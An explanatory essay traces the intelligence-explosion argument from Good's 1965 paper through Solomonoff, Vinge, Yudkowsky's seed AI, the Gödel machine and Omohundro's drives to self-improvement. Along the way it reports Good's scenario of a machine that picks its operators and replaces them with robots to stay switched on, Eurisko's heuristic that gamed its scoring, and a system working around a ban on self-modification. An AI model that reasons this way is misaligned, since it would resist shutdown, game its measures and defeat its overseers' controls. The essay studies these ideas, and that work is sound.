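# How the self-improvement drive supplied a motive for the intelligence explosion

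## Good's 1965 argument and the motive it leaves out

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, in which each generation of machines produces a more capable one. The name comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked beside Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that once people had built a machine cleverer than any human, it could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Both people who fear advanced AI and people who look forward to it have returned to the argument ever since. If Good was right, there may be little time between the first such machine and machines that nobody can understand.

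Good gave reasons to think that such a machine could produce its successor, but wrote very little about why it would. In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would want to improve itself, and later writers took this claim as the motive Good had not supplied. Whether it fits depends on exactly what Good's text left out.

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor takes the anatomy exam only because the career requires it. A machine might seek a better machine for either reason. Its builders might have made improvement its final goal, or it might have a different final goal and work out that a more capable machine would achieve it sooner.

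Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at finding further improvements. Good had a version of this idea before 1965. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) defined learning for any organization that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organization learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is also a procedure, which Good called "type II", and a system can learn to do that better too, and so on. A chess program that plays better after practice has learned in the ordinary sense. If it also gets better at practising, so that each further hour of practice yields more than the last, its improvement has become recursive. Good's definition starts from an organization that already has an aim, and he did not discuss in the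 lecture where the aim comes from.

### The passage step by step

Good began his 1965 argument by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He then observed that designing machines is one of these activities. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore far surpass every human at designing machines, and Good concluded that it "could design even better machines."

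Strictly, the definition implies only that the machine is a better designer than any human. To conclude that it could design a machine better than itself, one has to add that humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a designer who far surpasses them ought to be able to improve on their work. This addition is reasonable, but the definition compares the machine with "any man", and no single person would have built it. A machine might outdo each of its engineers and still fall short of several thousand of them working together for years.

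The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) distinguished these levels in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. One of his milestones is a machine with roughly the problem-solving capacity of one human in certain fields, the next is a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and the last is a machine with many times that capacity. He thought researchers could get from the first of these to the second in not much more than ten years, mainly by building ten thousand copies of the original machine as hardware grew cheaper. If he was right, Good's argument still holds despite this weakness, but the intelligence explosion would take longer.

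Good went straight from the claim that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" to the conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He left the reader to infer that the process repeats. The better machine is also ultraintelligent by Good's definition, so it could design a better one in turn, for as long as better machines remain possible.

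"Unquestionably" is a strong word from a statistician, and Good was more cautious about whether humans would build the first ultraintelligent machine. In the paper's conclusions, he judged it "more probable than not" that they would do so within the twentieth century. He expressed no doubt about what machines would do after that. He wrote that the first one will lead to an explosion, and his introduction says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones.

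### From "could" to "would"

An architect may be able to design a better house than the one she lives in. It does not follow that a better house will go up. The improvement may be too slight to justify the trouble, the town may refuse permission, or she may like the house she has. Good's semicolon passes over all of these possibilities at once. For the conclusion to follow, four conditions have to hold, and they have to hold again at each generation:

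- Capacity: the machine is able to design a machine more capable than itself.
- Sufficient returns: each round of design yields enough extra capability, soon enough, for the process to speed up or at least keep going.
- Opportunity: the machine, or someone acting on its designs, has the equipment, money, time and freedom to build the successor.
- Motive: the machine, or someone who directs it, wants the successor enough to bring it about.

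Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies the capacity to design better machines, so he did not have to argue for that capacity separately. The harder question, which is empirical and open, is whether anyone can build a machine that meets the definition, and most of his paper addresses it. He offered a theory of how groups of neurons store and recall meaning, and argued for large artificial neural networks.

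Good made one guess about returns. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. That is an optimistic estimate for a single step, from human ability to far beyond it, and it doesn't cover the steps after that. If the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the next 5% more capable than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine can design a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about a fifth more capable than the original designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later took Good's paragraph as the starting point for *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the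 explosion as a growth problem that depends on the returns a system gets from reinvesting its cognitive work in its own improvement.

Good hardly discusses opportunity in his 1965 argument, although he knew that ultraintelligent machines would be expensive. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. Even when a machine has designed its successor, somebody has to pay for the parts. Good did expect the first ultraintelligent machine to have a multimillion-dollar computer and information-retrieval system "under its direct control", which would give it considerable resources. But if its successors cost anything like as much as it did, the people who hold the money can stop the process at any generation, however good the designs are.

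The remaining issue is motive. A missing or contrary motive can keep a system from using its ability to create more intelligent ones. The philosopher David Chalmers, who reconstructed Good's argument in 2010, called this obstacle a "motivational defeater," and Good had seen an example of one.

### The machine that refused

Right after the famous paragraph, Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of a job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, "even if machines can be egotistical", because the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment."

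This is a neat answer to the machine in the story. A worker who fears being replaced has less to fear from better tools, because the worker keeps the job. But the answer only removes a reason to refuse improvements without giving the machine a reason to seek them, and Good again writes only "could". His answer is consistent with a machine that is content with its job and present equipment and never acquires new parts.

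The answer also changes the process. In the main argument one machine designs another, but here one machine rebuilds itself piece by piece, and there is no successor in the ordinary sense. Good moved from the first process to the second in a sentence and treated them as interchangeable. They may be nearly interchangeable with respect to capacity, but they differ in motive, because, as his own story shows, a machine can have every reason to improve itself and a strong reason not to build its rival.

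### Whose motive Good had in mind

Most of the wanting in Good's paper is done by people. Its first sentence reads: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." That is a reason for humans to build one, and to hurry. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, put it down to the threats Good saw around him, among them the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, from which only better thinking could rescue humanity. Barrat also noticed that people who quote Good nearly always leave this sentence out. (Good may not have held to it. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.)

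Good also addressed his discussion of value to funders. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He doubted that sponsors would pay more than a "millikeynes", about a hundred million pounds. A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the investment would be worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success. He hoped that what people and computers achieved together by 1980 or so would encourage large grants. His argument explains rather well why there might be a first machine.

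The 1959 lecture is more explicit about what happens next. Good wrote that once a good enough machine exists, at a cost of perhaps a hundred million dollars, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an explosion will clearly occur at that point. The machine does not need to want a successor, because someone puts it to work designing one. Good went on to say that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings." The machines therefore have aims chosen by people, but the aim he recommended does not mention building better machines. Serving human beings might turn out to require better machines, but Good did not make that connection.

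By 1965 Good had added a condition. He wrote that people will never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Quotations often drop this clause too, as Barrat pointed out. Docility is a condition for humans being able to stop inventing. Good described the explosion in an earlier sentence and did not make it depend on docility. He seems to have expected the explosion whether or not the machine obeys.

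But those two cases need different motives. A docile machine will design a better one if people ask it to. The motive is then human, and Good had described it at length. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine, and he put its economic value at a megakeynes. But an explosion that depends on requests can stop when the requests stop. People might be satisfied with the machine they have, or become frightened after a few more. "Unquestionably" then amounts to a forecast that humans will go on asking, which is plausible but is a claim about politics and economics more than about machines.

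If the machine is not docile, it will build a successor only if it has its own reason to, and Good gave no such reason. He expected people to educate the machine partly through positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, but he did not discuss what it would come to want as a result. This case also alarms people most, because nobody could stop the process. It is where Good's argument is weakest, and an argument like Omohundro's would have to supply the missing motive.

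Good (1970) came closer to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, which proposed an association for dealing with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), reprinted a passage from the article in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, as part of a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. In that passage, Good considered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off, and thought it would not be so easy. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots to make sure that nobody cut the power. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. The machine in this scenario has a motive of its own, to stay switched on, but Good did not say where that motive came from or whether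 a wish for greater intelligence would come with it. He raised motivation as a problem of control and never made it a premise in the argument for the explosion.

### Turing, Solomonoff and Vinge

Others before and after Good also described a runaway of this kind without saying who would want it. John von Neumann, in 1949 lectures that lukeprog also quoted, held that automata below a critical level of complexity can only produce simpler automata. Above that level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. The question of motive doesn't arise because the purpose of these automata is to produce automata, and the explosion depends entirely on how the process is arranged.

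Turing's 1951 version relies even less on an agent. Once machine thinking had started, he wrote, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He was thinking of machines that learn. A learning machine may improve simply by being used, so for a while it can get better without anyone wanting it to. This avoids the gap in Good's argument only until the machine has improved as much as it can by learning alone. Eventually it would presumably need more hardware or a different design, and someone would have to decide to provide it.

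Solomonoff is the most precise of the three, because he wrote down equations, and in equations one can see where the motive goes. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Let *R* be the rate at which people spend money on AI computers that enlarge the community. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*.

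The community grows with spending, and grows faster as computers get cheaper. Computers get cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community working on them. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, as he took it to be doing already. Combining the equations gives

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

The squared term produces the explosion. For any positive *R*, *c* goes to infinity in a finite time: 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. An *R* of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point. But he thought hundredfold growth in about eleven years was very likely on a budget of ten million dollars a year.

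If *R* is zero, the community stays at 1 forever, computers keep getting cheaper at the old pace, and there is no explosion. The motive in Solomonoff's model is *R*, which is a budget. His artificial computer scientists help to speed up the construction of the next machines because people keep buying them and giving them that work. Even the milestone he named for self-improvement is a machine that "could usefully work on the problem", and researchers made the attempts he reported. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not yet got his program Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

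The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge identified competition as the human motive. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He reasoned similarly that safety rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less able than an unrestrained one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. Competition is a stronger motive than Good's appeal to survival because it does not require anyone to think the outcome good, so even a government that dreaded the machine could build it.

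But Vinge's motive, rivalry among humans, may not explain the explosion itself. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the clause about docility, and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, rivalry can explain why people build the first superhuman machine but not what it does afterwards, since the rivals no longer direct it. Vinge wrote only that he saw "no reason why" such machines would not create even cleverer ones, sooner each time. In Good's science fiction story, the machine's motive was to keep its job.

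## Seed AI around 2000: self-improvement built in by the programmer

Good briefly suggested that a machine afraid for its job could improve itself instead of building a rival. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, helped found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that planned to create an AI more intelligent than any human. He replaced Good's sequence of machines with a single program that rewrites itself, which he called a seed AI. His 1999 mailing-list message *Re: seed AI* defines it as an AI that understands its own code and can change it.

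Such a program avoids some of the trouble with Good's version. His ultraintelligent machines were expensive hardware, and somebody had to pay for each new one. A program that edits its own code needs only some computing time to produce a new version, at least until it outgrows its computer. It also has no reason to fear the new version as a rival, if it regards that version as itself. Yudkowsky had also started from hardware. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 essay in which he put the singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, in 2021, based on hardware trends and a simple model in which better hardware helps to improve hardware.

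A program that can rewrite itself may have no motive to do so. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that programmers would have to provide one. Rob Harris, another member of the list, had complained that people imagine an AI would do everything unless restrained, when its builders actually have to tell it what to do. "Hear, hear!" replied Yudkowsky (1999) in *Re: AI*, and he called the mistake the "general motive" fallacy. Within two years he had described a motive that programmers would not need to write in. But much of his early work concerns the capacity for self-improvement, which he could study in an older program.

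### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built the program Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts they operated on, so one heuristic could examine, alter or discard another, or make a narrower version of it. Each heuristic had a numerical worth that rose when it contributed to a valuable result. In 1981 Lenat entered a fleet designed with Eurisko in a national tournament of the war game Traveller and won. He reviewed the program's results as it worked, and afterwards gave himself about 60% of the credit.

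One of the heuristics that Eurisko produced soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This improved the program by the measure Lenat had given it, but not in any way he cared about. That measure alone determined the direction of improvement, and Lenat had to notice the fault and correct it.

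Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, thought that AI researchers had wasted Eurisko by treating it as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have kept it as a tool. He conceded that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but called them unprecedented, and complained that hardly anyone had reused the idea of heuristics that modify themselves. He guessed that this was because the source code was not open and nobody could rebuild so complex a system in an afternoon.

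### What a seed AI has to understand

Yudkowsky set out his design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and then, in a more academic form, in *Levels of Organization*. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* compares the builders' task to planting a seed rather than constructing an oak, because they only have to start a process of improvement that will not stall, not bring the AI to any particular level of intelligence. The later paper defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement."

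Self-understanding is the demanding part of this definition. Yudkowsky divided it into four stages:

1. The AI can change its code without changing what the code does, as an optimizing compiler does when it turns a program into faster machine instructions.
2. It can recognise what a piece of code is for. It would see, for example, that two programs which store a list in different ways serve the same purpose, and could exchange one for the other.
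3. It can connect an algorithm with simple measures of how much the algorithm helps its thinking, such as how quickly it finds the right concept. It could then invent new algorithms and test them.
4. It has a concept of intelligence as the product of all its parts working together, and can trace that concept down to its own source code. It could then add a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way.

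Even at the last stage, a seed AI's inventions may be worse than what the programmers had already written. But Yudkowsky expected that a seed AI could become good at programming fairly early if its builders gave it a sense for code comparable to human sight. He compared human programmers, who lack this sense, to a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time.

The AI changes itself at different levels. Basic computing processes produce mental talents, which combine with experience to produce skill in a particular field. If that field is programming, the AI can use its skill to rewrite the basic processes. Better processes improve its talents and skill, so it can further improve parts it has already rewritten. If it has rewritten only a few small parts, this second round of improvement will be small and may be the last.

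Yudkowsky contrasted this loop with the growth of human knowledge. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have stayed much the same since our species arose. He called this kind of growth weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, whatever is doing the improving also gets better.

Strong self-improvement need not be fast. Yudkowsky compared it to climbing a ladder, where a program on each rung must find enough possible improvements to reach the next. A program with a fixed set of tricks runs out of them. A somewhat better one can keep finding improvements by searching, but may need exponentially more computing power for each further step. He declined to predict exponential growth in the early stages because the program's intelligence would be very weak at first, and he expected human programmers to do nearly all the work for a long time.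 He warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI." The seed AI entry on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, describes a simpler process in which a program of minimal intelligence rewrites itself up to the human level without human intervention.

In *Levels of Organization*, the motive comes from people at every stage Yudkowsky described. At first the AI would improve small parts of itself according to "clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers", as Eurisko's heuristics did under Lenat's scoring. If it needed a bigger computer, impressive results might persuade somebody to fund one. Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a seed AI because humanity was approaching a point where it would need more than human intelligence to survive. This reason closely resembles the first sentence of Good's paper. Yudkowsky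 wrote little there about what the AI itself would want, a question he had taken up a year earlier.

### The subgoal nobody has to write in

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how an AI could remain benevolent while it rewrote itself. He called final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals". He observed that some subgoals serve so many supergoals that they "will pop up even if not designed." He considered "acquisition of personal effectiveness" the most obvious example, and he listed "self-enhancement" first among the subgoals of this kind that designers could use. He had thus outlined the self-improvement drive six years before Omohundro.

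Yudkowsky argued that a system with a goal that it foresees will need attention for a long time has reason to want the future to contain something that shares the goal and is good at achieving it. The system already shares the goal, so the simplest course is to survive and become more capable. But this reasoning doesn't favour the system itself over an equally capable being with the same goal, even one newly arrived from the star Aldebaran. A machine of Yudkowsky's kind would therefore hand over its job to any successor that it trusted to do the same work better, unlike the machine in Good's story, which refused to build a better machine because it wanted to keep its job.

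Yudkowsky also said where the reasoning fails. If an AI has a goal that it can achieve permanently, then once it has done so, neither its own existence nor greater ability is worth anything to it. An AI with the goal of shutting itself down will not try to survive. He wrote that it is "merely an interesting fact about configuration space", meaning the range of possible minds, that a subgoal serves most goals, and that this gives the subgoal no special power in any one mind. An AI has no reason to improve itself if doing so gets in the way of its actual goal.

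Yudkowsky had already reached Omohundro's later conclusion about self-improvement and identified several of its exceptions. He also predicted that an AI would try to keep its present goals and that it might turn all the matter within reach into computers. He listed both as subgoals for designers to avoid. In his example of the second, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system into computing machinery to do it. He did not have a general argument from the theory of rational choice. He reasoned informally about what an AI with a "generic" goal system would pursue, so anyone who doubts that real systems will be generic in this way need not accept his argument.

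He also drew a different conclusion from it. He thought that convergent subgoals were no great obstacle to a benevolent AI, and even a convenience, because its programmers would not have to give it self-improvement as a separate goal. If greater ability would help it to do good, it would want greater ability for that reason. So when Yudkowsky called a seed AI "designed for self-improvement", he meant that the programmers directly supplied the ability to improve and full access to the source code, but not the wish to improve. This change is also consistent with his agreement with Harris in 1999. No AI has a motive in general, but nearly any particular motive that programmers give it may produce a motive to improve itself.

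But he did not use the subgoal to argue that an intelligence explosion would happen. In the section on what to expect, his default was a seed AI that becomes superintelligent about as fast as physics allows, which he attributed to the dynamics of recursive self-improvement. The AI in that scenario improves itself because people built it to. He used convergence mostly to predict how an AI would behave if the attempt to make it benevolent had failed. Later writers on AI risk were mainly concerned with that case.

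### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, put self-rewriting into mathematical form in 2003. He called his design the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One acts in the world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, itself included. Its designer also gives it a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility of being in state *s* at time *t*, in environment *Env*, is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, which ends at time *T*:

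*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*].

The search program looks for a piece of code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that

*u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(leave the machine as it is and keep searching).

The machine runs a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so is better than waiting. The new code may replace any part of the old, including the search program. Waiting includes the option of every rewrite that the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that holding out for a better one is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best choice open to it, given its axioms and utility function.

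Suppose a machine earns 10 units of reward a day and has 100 days left. A rewrite would raise this to 12 units a day, but the machine would earn nothing for the ten days it took to make the change. It can expect 1,080 units with the rewrite and 1,000 without, so if it can prove this, and further searching offers nothing better, it makes the change. With 50 days left, it can expect 480 units with the rewrite and 500 without, so it doesn't make the change, because it improves itself only to gain more reward.

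The designer decides what counts as reward. If the reward is one unit a day whatever happens, and the machine cannot lengthen its life, the two sides of the inequality are always equal and the machine never rewrites anything. The designer also wrote the search for rewrites, which runs from the start as part of the initial software, without the machine having judged it worthwhile. In Yudkowsky's 2001 account, an AI would have to work out for itself that improvement serves its goal. A Gödel machine checks whether a rewrite would serve its goal because Schmidhuber programmed it to, and the goal affects only the result of the check.

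LessWrong's entry describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of an AI that becomes smarter "within its original purpose." That is a fair description of which changes the machine would accept, but it doesn't establish how many the machine would find. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a certain rewrite would help may be one of them. Schmidhuber acknowledged this limit, and a machine that ran into it would leave good improvements unused, however much they would advance its goal. Even when a proof exists, the search for it may take longer than the machine has.

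### A seed AI by 2010

None of these designs had produced an explosion, but Yudkowsky expected one soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed 2010 as the target date for a seed AI that would improve itself past human intelligence, and 2005 if possible. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it." In 2001 the Singularity Institute projected that its final-stage AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess in those years had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened that range at both ends until any date outside it seemed unlikely.

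By 2020 nobody had built a seed AI. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counted the forecast among several in which Yudkowsky had been too confident. He also thought that the technical work behind it had proved to be of little use, including the programming language Flare, which the institute had announced for the purpose. Defenders replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky had been very young and had since disowned his writing from that period. The forecast is poor evidence about when AI will improve itself, but it helps show how people reasoned at the time. Yudkowsky thought an explosion might be less than ten years away, and he was counting on a small team that intended to cause one.

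In 2001, Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence in "weeks or hours", just as engineers should build a bridge for the heaviest possible traffic. He also thought an extremely rapid rise was the most likely outcome.

### The chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky's best-known early statement of the case is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted around 2006 and published in 2008 in a volume on global catastrophic risks. He argued that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast. Citing Good, he called recursive self-improvement the obvious reason. As the AI becomes smarter, it can rewrite its own internal functions to work better, which makes it smarter still and better at the next rewrite.

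To explain why this might happen suddenly, Yudkowsky compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer. For a long time, each splitting atom caused slightly less than one other atom to split on average, so every chain of reactions died out. When the average rose to about 1.0006, the reaction grew by itself. Yudkowsky suggested that improvements to an AI could behave the same way. If each one leads to 0.9994 others on average, one improvement by the programmers produces about 1,700 in total, counting itself, and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, there is no mathematical limit to the total. Researchers making slow, steady progress could cross from the first case to the second without noticing much difference beforehand.

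The comparison works for the returns on self-improvement, but it leaves out motive. Unlike a uranium nucleus, which needs no motive to split when it absorbs a neutron, an AI that has found a possible improvement needs a motive to carry it out, unless its programmers have made that step automatic.

Yudkowsky knew this kind of mistake well. In the same chapter he made fun of people who reason that a superintelligence could bake city-sized cheesecakes and conclude that the future will be full of them, without asking whether it would want to bake them. Yet in his own passage on recursive self-improvement, he went from what the AI "can rewrite" to the improvements it then makes, much as Good had gone from "could" to "would". The convergent subgoal Yudkowsky had described in 2001 would have supplied the missing motive, but he did not mention it in that passage.

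## Omohundro's argument that any goal-seeker would want to improve itself

In 2007 Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build a program that could rewrite itself. One of his reasons was the poor state of ordinary software. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, recalled that an error in the flight software had blown up a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds into its flight, and he calculated that the average programmer produced about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that people should not write software at all. The program he wanted would have formal models of its own code, programming language and hardware. It would monitor itself as it ran and could change any part of itself to perform better. Nobody had built one, though he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

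This resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI, but Omohundro also argued that any system with a goal would want to improve itself once it was capable enough, even if nobody had designed it to. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion informally in 2001, about AIs with a "generic" goal system. Omohundro's argument was more systematic, and much of it came from the economic theory of rational choice.

### From a goal to a wish to improve

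Omohundro's most compact version comes from a talk on 4 November 2007 at the Foresight Vision Weekend, where he asked the participants to imagine a world with self-improving AI and advanced nanotechnology. A goal-driven system, Omohundro explained, considers the actions it might take and chooses whichever leads to its goals more than the others would. He filled in some further steps in a conference talk the following March, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Put together, the argument is this:

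1. A goal-seeking system takes the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions it could take.
3. A good change makes the system better at pursuing its goal for the rest of its existence.
4. Such a change is therefore worth a great deal to the system, which has a strong reason to look for one and carry it out.
5. A bad change also lasts, so the system has a strong reason to understand itself before it changes anything.

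The argument doesn't depend on the system's goal. Omohundro told the conference that he didn't care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. A system can "want" to improve itself in the same sense that a chess program "wants" to take the queen when that move comes out best in its calculations. The word doesn't imply that either has feelings.

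Economists write the choice in the first step as a sum. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. *U*(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, a number for how much the system values it, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the system gives to that outcome if it takes the action. A rational agent, in the economists' sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility and corrects its probabilities as it sees what happens. The agent's preferences are all in *U* and its beliefs are all in P, so it can learn about the world without changing what it is after.

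Self-improvement does not have to appear in *U*. It is an instrumental goal, entering the calculation only as an action that makes high-utility outcomes more probable. Good's argument needed something like this, because it can give a machine a reason to improve itself even if its builders never thought of it.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's favourite example was a robot whose only final goal is to win chess games. He gave no figures, but adding some helps to show how strong the robot's reason to improve itself is and what that reason depends on.

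Suppose the robot wins 100 chess games a day and will run for 1,000 days. If it leaves itself alone, it will win 100,000 games. It could instead spend the first ten days rewriting its search algorithm, without playing, and then win 110 games a day for the remaining 990 days, for a total of 108,900. The robot does not value self-improvement for its own sake, but it chooses the rewrite because that wins it 8,900 more games.

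In general, let *T* be the time the robot has left, *k* the time the rewrite takes, and *g* the fractional gain in its rate of winning. The rewrite pays if

(*T* − *k*)(1 + *g*) > *T*.

The original rate of 100 games a day has dropped out, because it multiplies both sides. A weak player and a strong one face the same choice, and so would a machine that sorts mail, provided that its goal is to sort as much as possible. Rearranging gives the shortest remaining life for which the robot should bother:

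*T* > *k*(1 + *g*)/*g*.

If the rewrite takes ten days and raises the robot's rate of winning by 10%, the break-even point is 110 days, so the robot should rewrite itself only if it has more time than that left. If the rewrite doubled the rate, the break-even point would be 20 days. If it added only 1%, the break-even point would be 1,010 days, and our robot, with 1,000, would end up with 99,990 wins, 10 fewer than if it had kept playing.

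The robot also has a reason to make the 10% rewrite early. Each day of delay means ten fewer games, because the robot spends that day playing at the old rate. If it waits until halfway through its life, it gains 3,900 games instead of 8,900. Omohundro (2013) made both points without the arithmetic in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He wrote that a system uses resources once to become more efficient and benefits over its whole lifetime, so it does best to make the change early.

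So far the robot has known in advance that the rewrite would work. Usually it would have to search for an improvement and might not find one. Suppose that ten days of searching have a probability *p* of producing the 10% gain and otherwise produce nothing. The robot can then expect 99,000 + 9,900*p* wins, which is more than 100,000 whenever *p* is above about 0.101, so a chance of slightly more than one in ten justifies the search. Omohundro's argument depends on the robot searching for improvements, not just accepting those it is offered, because an improvement that nobody looks for may never turn up.

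Now suppose the robot has thought of a change that, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to raise or lower its rate of winning by 10%. If it makes the change blindly and cannot undo it, it can expect 99,000 wins, fewer than if it left itself alone. But if it first spends ten days studying its own workings to find out which effect the change will have, it can make the change only if it helps. It then expects 107,800 wins half the time and 99,000 the other half, for an average of 103,400, which is more than it would win by leaving itself alone. This is why Omohundro expected systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves and to want to know in detail how they work. They would also want a clear statement of their own goals, since a careless rewrite might change those too.

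Each of these calculations takes effort, and the robot could in principle spend all its time deciding how much time to spend on improving itself. In the Stanford lecture, Omohundro said that thinking about what to do is itself an action with drawbacks and benefits, and that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. The robot should stop looking for improvements when another day of looking is worth less than a day of chess. His argument therefore gives a system a reason to improve itself up to a point, which may come early or late. Whether a second rewrite would help as much as the first is a separate question.

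### What a drive is

Omohundro called self-improvement a "drive", and the abstract of his February 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." His comparison with human and animal drives can mislead, because hunger evolved and people feel it whether or not they have worked out that eating would do them good. A chess robot's drive to improve itself is only the result of a calculation like the one above, so if the calculation comes out against self-improvement, the robot has no remaining urge to improve.

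The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for designers who block the drive. They could give the robot a utility function that subtracts 10,000 games for any change to its own code. The rewrite would then be worth 98,900 games instead of 108,900, and the robot would go on playing without it. In the talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro said that a system whose top-level goal contradicts a drive does not have to follow the drive, but that ignoring it has an economic cost. Here the robot gives up 8,900 games of chess. The penalty outweighs the robot's reason to improve but does not remove it, and a cleverer robot might look for a way to get the better algorithm without incurring the penalty. Omohundro thought in 2008 that forbidding self-improvement would eventually fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system would treat any barrier to a useful change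 as another problem to solve.

As a definition, though, the phrase is too strong. The robot that could gain only 1% has no reason to rewrite itself, even though nobody has counteracted the drive, because the rewrite would take more resources than it is worth. Omohundro could reply that AI systems may last a very long time, and in *AGI-08 Talk* he described a system that improves its algorithms as having "better performance forever". If *T* is unlimited, any lasting gain, however small, eventually outweighs the finite resources used for the rewrite. So the drive is close to universal among systems that care about the distant future and expect to be around for it. For systems that expect to run for a week, or care only about this week, it depends on whether the week's gain outweighs the resources used.

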